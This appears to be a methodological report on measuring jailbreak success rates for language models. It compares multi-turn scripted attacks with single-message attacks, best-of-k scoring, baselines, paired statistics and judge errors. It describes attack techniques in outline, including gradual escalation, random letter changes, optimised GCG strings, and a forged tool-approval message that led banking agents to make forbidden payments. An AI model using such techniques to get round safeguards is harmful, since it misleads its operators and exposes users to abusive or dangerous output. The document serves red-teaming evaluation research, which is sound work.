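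In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 10,389 scripted conversations, each with two to six attacker messages. Three language models wrote the scripts. The researchers ran each script on several target models, kept the scripts that succeeded often enough, trained the script-writing models on them, and repeated the process. In later tests with one attempt per script, GPT-4.1 mini gave a harmful reply to 75% of the scripts according to one judge and 80% according to another.

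The same two judges agreed less closely on a small DeepSeek model, for which they reported 83% and 27%. Human raters agreed with the judge that gave the higher figure on 77% of a sample of replies and with the other on only 13%.

Song and colleagues also compared their scripts with single messages written for the same harmful goals. The scripts succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. However, the single messages came from a different attack generator, and the researchers don't describe selecting them for success as they did the scripts, so the comparison favored the scripts. The largest reported gain from six turns, 44.8%, is also flattering, because the researchers looked for it among the five categories of harm where single messages had the lowest success rates.

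None of these three studies reports a toxic rate, and their requests cover many kinds of harm besides harassment and hate speech. The Scale AI study, the most relevant of the three to abuse, found that automated attacks had more trouble than people did with several categories, including harassment and bullying. This suggests that automated single-message tests may especially understate this kind of harm.

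The closest measurement of toxicity itself is Narayan and colleagues' fifteen-round code test, in which Llama 3 8B's rate of toxic replies rose steeply. Each round started from the most toxic earlier reply, so the rise combines the effects of repetition, selection and earlier text.

### Longer conversations or more chances?

A five-turn conversation gives the judge five replies to examine. If one success anywhere is enough, the result resembles a best-of-five rate, even if the earlier turns did nothing to weaken the target model. One way to reduce this advantage is to score only the last reply. With *v<sub>t</sub>* as the judge's verdict on the reply at turn *t* (1 for success, 0 for failure) and *T* as the last turn, the two rules are

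$$\text{any-turn success}=\max_{t\le T} v_t\qquad\qquad \text{final-turn success}=v_T$$

Another reason Feng and colleagues use final-turn success as their main measure is that scoring the last reply with an independent judge removes some false successes. Many attackers consult a judge after every reply and stop as soon as it reports a success. Judges make mistakes, and a language model acting as judge can give different verdicts on the same reply, so some of these reported successes will be false.

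The tests used 159 HarmBench requests and five target models, ranging from Qwen2.5 3B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table shows one-attempt rates averaged over the five models, counting each whole conversation as one attempt.

| Attacker | Final-turn success | Any-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT, which escalates using a list of strategies | 17.6% | 63.0% |
| Crescendo, which escalates gradually | 42.8% | 47.9% |
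| X-Teaming, which uses several cooperating models | 52.2% | 60.1% |
| SEMA, which writes seven messages in advance | 67.4% | 83.8% |
| SEMA-Auto, which reads replies and decides when to stop | 82.2% | 88.8% |

The scoring rule changes the ranking. GOAT is last under final-turn scoring but ahead of Crescendo and X-Teaming under any-turn scoring. In roughly 45% of its conversations, GOAT drew a harmful reply but continued, and the judge did not count the final reply as harmful.

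Final-turn scoring therefore mainly penalises attackers that fail to stop in time, rather than giving every attacker the same number of chances. SEMA-Auto can still benefit from several tries, because it has up to ten turns and learned during training to end the conversation once it has succeeded. For toxic output, any-turn success is also closer to what a user experiences, because a polite reply at turn seven doesn't undo a threat the user received at turn three.

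Conversation length is also a misleading guide to risk under a stopping rule, because success ends conversations early and makes short ones look more dangerous. SEMA-Auto's successful conversations had a median of two turns, while its failures on HarmBench averaged 7.6.

Newer models resisted most attacks from attackers that had not been trained against them. With final-turn scoring on HarmBench, the best such attacker succeeded 6.3% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 10.7% on GPT-5.4 and 14.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. After Feng and colleagues trained SEMA-Auto against each model, its rates were 38.4%, 53.5% and 66.0%. SEMA, trained in the same way but unable to see the replies, reached 26.4%, 40.9% and 54.1%. Seeing the replies helped, but a fixed script achieved most of the same success. The comparison had no single-message attacker with equivalent training, so it can't show how much the conversation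 added to the success rate.

#### Matching the number of calls

Another approach is to give single-message attackers as many tries as a conversation has turns. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) limited conversations to five turns and adjusted the single-message methods to send the target model roughly as many messages. The table averages the success rates over three sets of harmful requests.

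| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single message, several tries** | | | |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 71.2% | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 43.2% | 30.9% | 3.3% |
| PAIR | 29.8% | 26.4% | 4.2% |
| **Conversation, untrained attacker** | | | |
| Crescendo | 55.8% | 21.7% | 8.5% |
| X-Teaming | 44.5% | 35.6% | 35.1% |
| MUSE-A | 44.5% | 15.6% | 5.1% |
| ActorAttack | 37.3% | 37.0% | 35.4% |

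How much conversation helps an attack seems to depend heavily on the target model. On Qwen and Llama, AutoDAN-Turbo beat all four conversational attacks, even though it used a small Qwen model as the attacker and they used the much stronger GPT-4o for at least part of the work. On gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model from 2025, every single-message method nearly always failed, while two of the conversational attacks succeeded about a third of the time. The stronger attacker may also explain part of their advantage on gpt-oss-20b, though it did little for the other two, Crescendo and MUSE-A.

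Trained conversational attackers did far better, with averages between 65% and 87% across the three targets. TRACE, which He and colleagues developed, did best. The researchers used the published version of Jailbreak-R1, the only trained single-message attacker, without training it on these targets. TRACE's lead over Jailbreak-R1 therefore reflects both the use of conversation and training against the target.

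The researchers also tested directly whether earlier turns contributed to the toxic reply. They deleted one of the exchanges before the last and had the target model answer the same final message again. In successful attacks, this made the final reply safe 47.1% of the time, and the other 52.9% of exchanges were apparently unnecessary. This is some of the clearest evidence that conversation does more than provide extra tries, since the final message often failed when an earlier exchange was missing.

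The exact split is less certain. If two earlier exchanges serve the same purpose, deleting just one would have no effect, even though the attack needed one of them. Deleting an exchange can also break an attack for a trivial reason, such as when the final message is a request to expand on something that was deleted.

The number of tries also matters when comparing conversational attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' MT-JailBench tests, lowering the limit from 50 exchanges to 10 and forbidding restarts cut Chain of Attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 81.1% to 45.9%. Crescendo's rate hardly changed, at 24.1% and 24.8%. Under the lower limit, and with three judges having to agree that an attack succeeded, Crescendo and X-Teaming ranked in the top two on all four target models. Both write each message in response to the conversation so far, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance.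 This fits the idea that reading the replies helps, though the attacks also differ in other ways.

#### One trick behind an average gain

When attacks succeed more often on average in longer conversations, almost all of the increase can come from a single type of attack. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written during a public contest to trick an AI banking agent into sending money. Each attack ran on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, once with only the attacker's final message and once with the full sequence of messages. An attack succeeded if the agent paid someone its rules did not allow it to pay. The study does not concern toxic language, but it is the only one here that compares the same human-written attacks in both forms.

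At the three policy levels that allowed payments to only some recipients, unprotected agents made a forbidden payment in 10 of 39,324 single-message runs and 130 of 37,518 full-sequence runs, a rate about 14 times as high. Most of the difference came from one attack category, which used fake structured data and accounted for 1 of the 10 single-message successes and 112 of the 130 full-sequence successes. Without that category, the counts are 9 and 18, about a twofold difference.

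In 103 of those 112 successes, all from eight contest sessions, the attacker inserted a forged message that made it look as if the agent's own tool had already approved the recipient. This trick worked on seven of the 14 models.

Even this may not be an effect of long context. The forged-approval cohort has 1,441 full-sequence runs but only 532 single-message runs, which is what 38 attempts on 14 models would produce. A likely explanation is that many attackers put the forgery in an earlier message, which the single-message replay left out. In that case, the short version lacked the most important part of the attack, and a single message containing both the forgery and the payment request might have worked as well as the full sequence.

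Uchibeke's company makes the payment safeguard that the benchmark was designed to test. This conflict of interest matters less for this comparison because the agents ran without the safeguard and an automatic check of the recipient determined whether each attack succeeded. But the successes are too few, and too concentrated in a few sessions, to give a general estimate of how much conversation adds to the success rate.

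### Multi-turn tests in system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic report multi-turn safety tests in the system cards they publish with new models, mostly comparing each model with its predecessors. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A model's ranking on single messages therefore may not match its ranking in conversation.

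Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns, but that in some risky contexts its replies were longer and more detailed than Anthropic considers desirable. In new multi-turn tests on election integrity, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline replies than Opus 4.8. The safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved the handling of harmful requests in both single messages and conversations, unlike the protective prompt in Ganguli and colleagues' study. Anthropic also found, in updated multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance, that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a user's aim earlier in the conversation than previous models did.

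These tests cover elections, surveillance and other harmful uses, and the comparisons are qualitative, so they provide little evidence of how often a persistent user could get abusive replies from a Claude model.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, from November 2025, describes offline tests without a live attacker. They typically use very long conversations in which earlier turns contain undesired replies from past models, and the new model has to continue from there. If the tester scores only one new reply per conversation, longer conversations don't give a model extra chances to fail, and every model is tested on the same history. The drawback is that the new model's own replies might never have led the conversation to that point.

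OpenAI discusses this design in connection with mental health, emotional reliance, self-harm and suicide, not insults or threats. According to its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the new tests on mental health and emotional reliance focus on cases that existing models were not yet handling well, and the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

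## When can the rates of two prompting strategies be compared?

In many of the tests described so far, the strategy with the higher rate also had more attempts, easier requests or a more skilled attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues give a general way to decide whether such a comparison supports a conclusion. Their examples are jailbreaks, but the reasoning applies equally to rates of toxic outputs.

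### What a rate estimates

Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds on 65% of a tester's requests and an older one on 40%. The new one did better in that test. But calling it the better jailbreak is also a claim about requests the tester never tried, so the two percentages are only estimates of how often each jailbreak succeeds in general.

Four choices define that underlying quantity. The goals are the base requests an attacker might pursue and how often each would come up. The conditions cover what the attacker knows and can do, such as whether they can change the system prompt. The success rule determines which replies count. The last choice is how to combine several attempts at one request, for example by counting the request if any of *k* replies succeeds. With that rule, the quantity is

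$$\alpha=\Pr_{q\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\text{some } j\le k \text{ has } s(q,r_j)=1\right]$$

Here *q* is a base request drawn from the distribution of goals 𝒟, *r<sub>j</sub>* is the reply to attempt *j* under the stated conditions, and *s* is the success rule applied without error. A real test uses a list of requests in place of 𝒟 and a judge in place of *s*.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is meaningful if it has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities. If a medical trial reported two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one, enrolling more patients would not make the comparison fair. Measurement validity means that the test measures those quantities accurately. The measurement is invalid if the requests do not represent the attacker's goals, or if the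 judge makes different errors for different strategies.

A comparison can be invalid even when both rates were measured with the same procedure. If a developer has trained a new model on the test requests, for example, the model may score better only because of that training. A valid comparison can also use different procedures. Comparing toxic replies in English and French requires one definition of toxic speech, but it may require different requests and judges for the two languages.

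Papers use the same names for different rules for combining attempts, so readers can easily misread which rule a paper used. Suppose a strategy has ten templates, each of which works on a different tenth of the requests. The best single template succeeds on 10% of requests, but the rate is 100% if a request counts as a success whenever any template works. Chouldechova and colleagues found the term "Top-1" used for both kinds of rate.

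### 392 attempts against one

Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who attacked Llama 2 13B Chat using Generation Exploitation, a method that varies the settings that control how a model chooses each word. Huang and colleagues ran every request under 49 settings and drew eight replies per setting, for a total of 392 replies per request. A scoring model selected the most harmful reply, and the judge ruled on that one. The attack success rate was 0.89.

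The rival method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), used 500 steps to refine a string of characters added to the request. Huang and colleagues then drew one reply per request, and the rate was 0.31. They concluded that their own method was more effective, but they were comparing roughly a best-of-392 rate with a one-attempt rate. If every request had a 0.56% chance of success per reply, 392 independent replies would give a rate of 0.89.

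Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a closer comparison would be to try 392 of the 500 strings GCG produced during its search and count a request as a success if any of them worked. The conditions would still differ, because an ordinary chatbot user can paste in a string but usually cannot change the word-choice settings.

In the temperature tests described earlier, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies per request under each setting to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, while the one-attempt rate mostly stayed near 0.2. The settings that looked most dangerous were mainly those that gave repeated attempts more variety.

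The best-of-49 rate can rise while the one-attempt rate stays flat. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The one-attempt and best-of-49 rates are then both 20%. At a higher temperature, the 20 easy requests succeed on 92% of attempts and the 80 hard ones on 2%. The one-attempt rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is about 70%.

Easy requests remain nearly certain to succeed at least once in 49 replies, because each reply has a 92% chance of success. For each hard request, the chance of at least one success rises from zero to 63%. Spreading the success chances across more requests therefore helps an attacker who can retry, even if it doesn't help one who can't.

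On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the average success rate of a single attempt rose more clearly with temperature.

### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

A weaker strategy can appear stronger if it gets more attempts. If a strategy has a 5% chance of success on every request and gets 20 independent attempts at each, its best-of-20 rate (the chance that at least one attempt succeeds) is 64%. That is higher than the rate of a strategy that has a 30% chance of success and gets only one attempt, though the second strategy would reach almost 100% with 20 attempts.

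Giving both strategies the same number of attempts removes the advantage of extra tries, but which one ranks higher can still depend on that number. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two strategies on GPT-4.1 mini with 159 HarmBench requests. One adds strings written by a trained model to the request, and the other randomly changes the request's letters and capitalisation. The random changes succeeded less often with one attempt but had overtaken the trained model by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

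Feng and colleagues explain such reversals by how the success chances vary between requests. They describe those chances with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large *k*, this gives

$$\text{best-of-}k\text{ rate}\approx 1-C\,k^{-a}$$

where *C* and *a* depend on the shape of the distribution. The exponent *a* is small when many requests have a chance very close to zero. If *a* is 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. If *a* is 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts. A strategy with a low one-attempt rate can therefore overtake another if it leaves fewer requests with almost no chance.

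The formula also lets a tester estimate the effect of many attempts from a smaller number. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the best-of-1,000 rate with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts gave an average error of 12.0 points, mainly because this method treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed. The fitted values apply only to the requests, strategy, model and judge used to fit them.

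*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks with up to 100 calls to the target model per request and found a similar reversal. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which tries and prunes many rewordings, succeeded on 60.5% of 200 HarmBench requests within five calls, while random changes to the text succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the random changes succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

The early lead is much more certain than the late one. A simple test that treats the two sets of results as independent gives a p-value below 0.001 at five calls and about 0.06 at 100. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two strategies were equally successful. The ranking at 100 calls also depended on the target. TAP led by 85.0% to 54.5% on GPT-4o, but the random changes led by 71.0% to 22.5% on gpt-oss-120b.

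For this reason, He and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate at every budget, so that readers can look up the rate for the number of attempts a realistic attacker would make.

### The plain request as a baseline

A strategy is useful only if it succeeds more often than the plain request does with the same number of attempts. Many studies instead send the plain request once and give the strategy dozens of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks on eight models gave the jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request and the plain requests only one.

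Chu and colleagues tried 160 plain requests once each on Llama 2 7B Chat and reported a success rate of 0.31. Their best jailbreak reached 0.88 on this model, and most of the others scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and got a rate of 0.83 when they counted a request as a success if any of its 50 tries succeeded.

The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 does not isolate what the best jailbreak adds. A temperature of 2.0 is also very high and can produce garbled text that a judge may misclassify. Still, the result is good evidence that a single plain attempt is too weak a baseline for a best-of-50 rate.

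Resampling is a useful baseline only if the replies vary. They barely vary at a temperature of zero, so a strategy that keeps changing its wording has an advantage that resampling cannot match. Random changes to spelling and capitalisation are then a stronger baseline, since they need no attacking model or plan. In the tests by He and colleagues, all target models ran at a temperature of zero, and these random changes had a higher average success rate than six of the seven attacks that used a language model to write or select prompts.

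### Equal attempts or equal cost?

Counting calls to the target model is useful because every attack has to make them, anyone can count them, and a service may limit or suspend an account that makes too many. He et al. count every reply the target model generates as a call, including refusals, blocked replies and replies used to prepare the attack, so one request that returns ten replies counts as ten calls.

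Counting only calls to the target model leaves out an attack's other work. In their comparison, the ReNeLLM attack averaged only 3.9 calls to the target model, the fewest of any attack with a reported average. But it often rewrote a prompt several times before sending it, and each rewrite required a call to the attacking model. No attack based on a language model needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every success rate the researchers examined.

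*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares attacks by the total computation used by the target model, the attacker and the judge, measured in trillions of arithmetic operations (TFLOPs). The table shows its results for Qwen2.5 7B on HarmBench, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds.

| Strategy | Success within ten attempts | Computation to reach 50% success, in TFLOPs |
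|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, chosen at random | 94% | 22.8 |
| PAIR, in which a model rewrites the prompt after each reply | 97% | 38.9 |
| GCG | 73% | 399.7 |

PAIR is slightly ahead when the strategies are compared by number of attempts, but the templates reach 50% with about 40% less computation. GCG uses far more computation per attempt because it first tests 128 candidate strings on the target model. A tester who gave each strategy ten attempts would therefore give GCG much more computation than the others.

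Computation is also an imperfect measure, because outsiders cannot calculate it for most commercial models and it excludes the time a person spends inventing a template. The number of messages is probably a more relevant measure for a user who types into a chatbot, while computation may be more relevant for someone running a downloadable model in bulk.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) uses the settings from each attack's original paper, because a common budget might keep an attack from working as intended. It reports the average number of tokens per query alongside the success rate. These settings are reasonable for checking whether a published attack works as described, but they are a weaker basis for ranking attacks, because a high success rate may come from a large budget.

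### Do the base requests test the right thing?

Giving two strategies equal budgets does not make their rates comparable if the requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that major AI companies' policies supposedly prohibited. On some models, plain requests about adult content or about disclosing the use of AI succeeded 80% to 94% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that answering many of them would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. One adult-content request, for example, was for tips on using adult dating apps.

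They also checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. Many of the others are questions about whether the model can do something, such as write campaign emails, and they leave out the details it would need. A model might reply that it can and request more information, and a judge could count that reply as a successful attack.

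The 0.83 rate for repeated plain requests comes from these 160 requests. It is evidence that the jailbreaks needed a better baseline, but does not mean that Llama 2 would eventually do 83% of the dangerous things an attacker might want.

A judge can score the language of a reply directly, so a request can be useful for testing toxic output even if it doesn't violate a policy. The request must still represent a situation in which abuse would matter. General requests for insults, which GPT-4 always answered in the 2023 tests, can be used to measure how toxic an answer is, but they are a poor test of whether a strategy gets past a safeguard.

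Choosing requests for their offensive wording does not solve this problem. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) paired each set of requests from five safety tests with each test's scoring method, on 13 open models. The requests in HarmEval, which its creators had filtered for high Perspective API scores, produced the least consistent results across scoring methods. The creators of the more consistent collections had selected requests for specific, answerable content. An offensively worded question can have a mild answer, which may make it unclear what a successful attack would look like.

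Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether different tests ranked the models similarly for the same type of harm. The rankings agreed relatively well for fraud and adult content but poorly for the category covering hate, harassment and violence. The analysis was exploratory and compared models rather than prompting strategies, but it still gives testers reason to doubt that a strategy's effect on one collection of hateful requests will carry over to another.

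Rates for different types of harm are also difficult to compare. If requests for insults succeed 40% of the time and requests for threats 10%, the model may be more prone to producing insults, or the test may use easier requests for insults. The comparison makes more sense if both sets of requests come from real conversations, because their difficulty is then part of what the tester wants to measure.

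Near-duplicate requests are a separate problem because five rewordings of one request provide little more evidence than one version, but give that request five times the weight in the overall rate. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found more duplication in safety datasets than in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, with unusually high duplication in one safety dataset of 520 requests.

### Designing a sound comparison

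Suppose a tester wants to know whether fictional framing (strategy B) leads to toxic replies more often than formal rewording (strategy A). A sound design could work as follows.

1. Before running anything, the tester writes down the kind of attacker, the rule for a toxic output and the number of attempts that matters. If real users rarely try more than five times, the main result should be a best-of-5 rate, with the one-attempt rate beside it.

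2. Next, the tester chooses the base requests, say 200. At least two people check that a toxic reply to each one would be a genuine failure. They remove near-duplicates and label each request by type of abuse, such as insults, threats or attacks on identity.

3. Every request goes to the target model in three forms: plain, rewritten with strategy A and rewritten with strategy B. Using the same requests prevents one strategy from getting an easier set.

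4. Each form gets the same number of replies, perhaps 20 per request. If a language model does the rewriting, it should write a new version for every attempt, so that one unlucky wording does not determine all 20 results.

5. The model version, system prompt, temperature, reply length and any content filters stay fixed. He and colleagues used dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 for this reason. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro they had to use whichever version the providers were serving at the time, so an exact repetition may not be possible.

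6. The tester saves every reply and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often did not explain exactly how they had calculated their rates, and that others could seldom correct the results later without such detailed records.

Saved replies allow the tester to calculate several rates from one experiment. If *c* of *m* replies to a request are toxic, the estimated chance that a random group of *k* contains at least one toxic reply is

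$$1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

If two of 20 replies to a request are toxic, the formula gives a rate of 10% for one attempt and about 45% for five. Averaging the five-attempt rates over all requests gives the best-of-5 rate. The formula cannot estimate a best-of-*k* rate if *k* is larger than the number of attempts the tester made per request.

Studies should report results separately for each type of abuse, because a strategy might increase insults and reduce threats while the overall rate stays the same. They should also report the computation an attack needs for each type of harm. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the computation needed to break a single model varied by up to about five times between types. Separating the results leaves fewer requests in each group, which makes each rate less certain. If 4 of 40 requests draw a toxic reply, the 95% confidence interval runs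 from about 4% to 23%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies.

A strategy should be tested on different requests from those used to develop it. Suppose a tester tries 20 templates on 100 requests and each template has a true success rate of 10%. If the results are independent, the highest-scoring template will score about 16% by luck. Testing that template on new requests removes this advantage.

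If two strategies differ in several ways, a fair comparison can show which one works better without showing why. MT-JailBench, by Zhang and colleagues, isolates the causes by replacing one part of a conversational attack at a time. With Crescendo as the starting point, changing how the attack writes its messages affected the success rate most. Changing how it rewords failed messages or decides when to retry had smaller effects. A tester could use the same method to separate the effect of a fictional frame from that of the rewording that comes with it.

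### Testing the difference

Suppose, for simplicity, that the tester draws one reply to each of the 200 requests under each strategy and gets these results.

| | Toxic under B | Not toxic under B |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic under A** | 8 | 4 |
| **Not toxic under A** | 14 | 174 |

The one-attempt rate is 6% for A (12 of 200) and 11% for B (22 of 200). An unpaired test, which treats the two sets of requests as unrelated, gives a p-value of about 0.07. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the tester could not rule out chance.

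A paired test uses the fact that both strategies faced the same requests. The 8 requests that were toxic under both strategies and the 174 that were toxic under neither do not favour A or B. Only the other 18 do, and they favour B by 14 to 4. If the strategies were equally likely to draw a toxic reply, each of the 18 would be like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 18 tosses would split at least this unevenly:

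$$p=2\sum_{x=0}^{4}\binom{18}{x}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{18}\approx 0.03$$

The paired test gives stronger evidence from the same replies because some requests are more likely than others to draw toxic replies under any strategy. If the two sets of results were unrelated, we would expect only about 1.3 requests to draw toxic replies under both strategies, but 8 did. Pairing removes much of this shared variation from the comparison. It would help little if requests that drew toxic replies under A were no more likely than others to do so under B.

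The exact test also gives fewer false alarms than its threshold allows. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) examined 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. At the 5% threshold, the exact test gave a false alarm at most 3.7% of the time. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in those scenarios, and it gives a p-value of about 0.02 in this example. The tester should choose between the two versions before seeing the results.

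A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large the difference might be. With *b* requests toxic only under A, *c* toxic only under B and *n* requests in total, the difference and its approximate standard error are

$$\hat d=\frac{c-b}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

Here the difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 9.1 if paired and from about −0.4 to 10.4 if unpaired. Strategy B probably draws more toxic replies, but the increase could be too small to matter or nearly twice the measured 5 points.

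#### Several replies per request

With 20 replies per request, the tester should first calculate the share of replies that are toxic for each request under each strategy. The difference between those two rates is one observation, and the standard error is calculated from how much the 200 differences vary. Treating the 4,000 replies for each strategy as independent would make the result look more precise than it is.

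Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups, because results within a group tend to be alike. *evalci* (2026) applies the same idea to repeated replies and, citing Miller, notes that the corrected errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. In the extreme case where a model gives the same reply ten times, treating the copies as independent makes the standard error about 3.2 times too small.

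More replies reduce only part of the uncertainty. For *n* requests with *m* replies each under both strategies,

$$\text{SE}^2\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{requests}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}}}{nm}$$

where the first variance measures how much the true effect differs between requests and the second measures the randomness of individual replies. Suppose the corresponding standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.4. With 200 requests, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points for one reply per request, 1.7 for ten and 1.4 for a hundred. After about ten replies, adding new requests would help much more.

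*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models to be 40% to 60% too small. An error of that size can change a conclusion, because a reported p-value of 0.03 should be about 0.28 if the true standard error is twice the reported one. The paper resamples whole questions to account for paraphrases of the same question. A tester can do the same with base requests by repeatedly drawing 200 of them at random, with replacement, and recalculating the difference between the two rates each time. Any near-duplicates should be drawn together.

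The paper also compares two samples from the same model, so there is no true difference between them. A tester could run strategy A twice with the same setup. Some requests would draw a toxic reply in only one run, but the analysis should rarely report a significant difference. If it often does, the standard errors are probably too small or something changed between the runs.

A non-significant result does not show that two strategies are equally effective. To show equivalence, the tester must decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, say 3 percentage points, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. In the example above, even the unpaired result would fail this test, because its interval includes differences of up to 10 points.

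## How far can automated judges distort the comparison?

The significance tests in the previous section assume that every verdict is correct. They account for random variation in the requests and replies the tester samples, but not for a judge that makes more mistakes on one strategy than on the other. Such a judge can make two equally effective strategies appear different, and collecting more replies makes the false difference look more certain.

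### From judge errors to a measured rate

Let *a* be the true rate, the share of replies that really are toxic under the tester's criterion. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic replies that it counts as toxic, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts. A reply can enter the measured rate *m* in two ways. Either it is toxic and the judge catches it, which happens for a share TPR × *a* of all replies, or it is harmless and the judge flags it anyway, which happens for a share FPR × (1 − *a*). Adding the two gives

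$$m=\text{TPR}\times a+\text{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a comparison can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In their example, two systems each give a harmful reply half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. On the first system, it catches 76% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured rates of harmful replies are therefore 46% and 60%, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

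If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for strategies A and B, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

$$m_B-m_A=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(a_B-a_A)$$

If the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same for every prompting strategy, the measured ranking is right on average as long as TPR exceeds FPR, but the measured gap is too small. Ratios can shrink more than differences. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, true rates of 1% and 5% produce measured rates of about 5.9% and 9.3%, so a fivefold increase looks like a 1.6-fold one, while the difference shrinks only from 4 percentage points to 3.4.

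False positives matter most when toxic outputs are rare, because nearly every reply is then harmless and could be wrongly flagged. If the true rate is 2%, the rate measured by the same judge is 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the replies it flags are harmless. In the earlier example of 200 requests, the measured rate was 11% for fictional framing and 6% for formal rewording. A judge that wrongly flagged about five more harmless replies in every hundred under fictional framing could produce the whole difference.

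Repeated attempts increase the distortion. Suppose a model never produces a toxic output, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies, with each error independent of the others. The measured best-of-25 rate would still be 22%, and the best-of-100 rate 63%.

### Same replies, different rates

Researchers often take their judge, and the definition of harm it applies, from earlier work. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest adopted a definition from earlier work or relied on the judge to determine what counted as harmful.

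Wan and colleagues then ran eight judges from these papers on the same replies. To get the replies, they sent 520 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, small models from 2023 and 2024. They used two attacks, GCG (the optimised-string attack) and one that edits the model's internal calculations to suppress refusals. The lead researcher labelled all 1,040 GCG replies by hand.

The two models were about equally vulnerable to GCG according to these human labels. Six of the eight judges also scored them within one percentage point of each other, but the other two showed a larger gap. The counts in the table were calculated from the paper's percentages and error totals.

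| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human labels:** success rate | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| **HarmBench classifier:** measured rate | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| True successes caught | 17 of 22 | 10 of 26 |
| Other replies wrongly counted | 6 | 0 |
| **OpenAI Moderation:** measured rate | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| True successes caught | 7 of 22 | 6 of 26 |
| Other replies wrongly counted | 11 | 34 |

The HarmBench classifier makes Llama 2 look weaker than Llama 3, mainly because it missed many successful attacks on Llama 3. Most of those misses were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation has the opposite effect because of false positives. Of the 34 Llama 3 replies it wrongly counted as successful attacks, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It scores the reply alone, so a refusal that mentions a bomb can count against the model.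 A toxicity classifier could make the same mistake when a refusal repeats the insult the model was asked to write.

The gap between the models remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons when OpenAI Moderation scored the outputs, but not when the HarmBench classifier did. One person assigned the human labels, using a written rule that counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly do harm. A stricter or looser rule would change the error counts, so some of the "misses" are disagreements about what counts as harmful.

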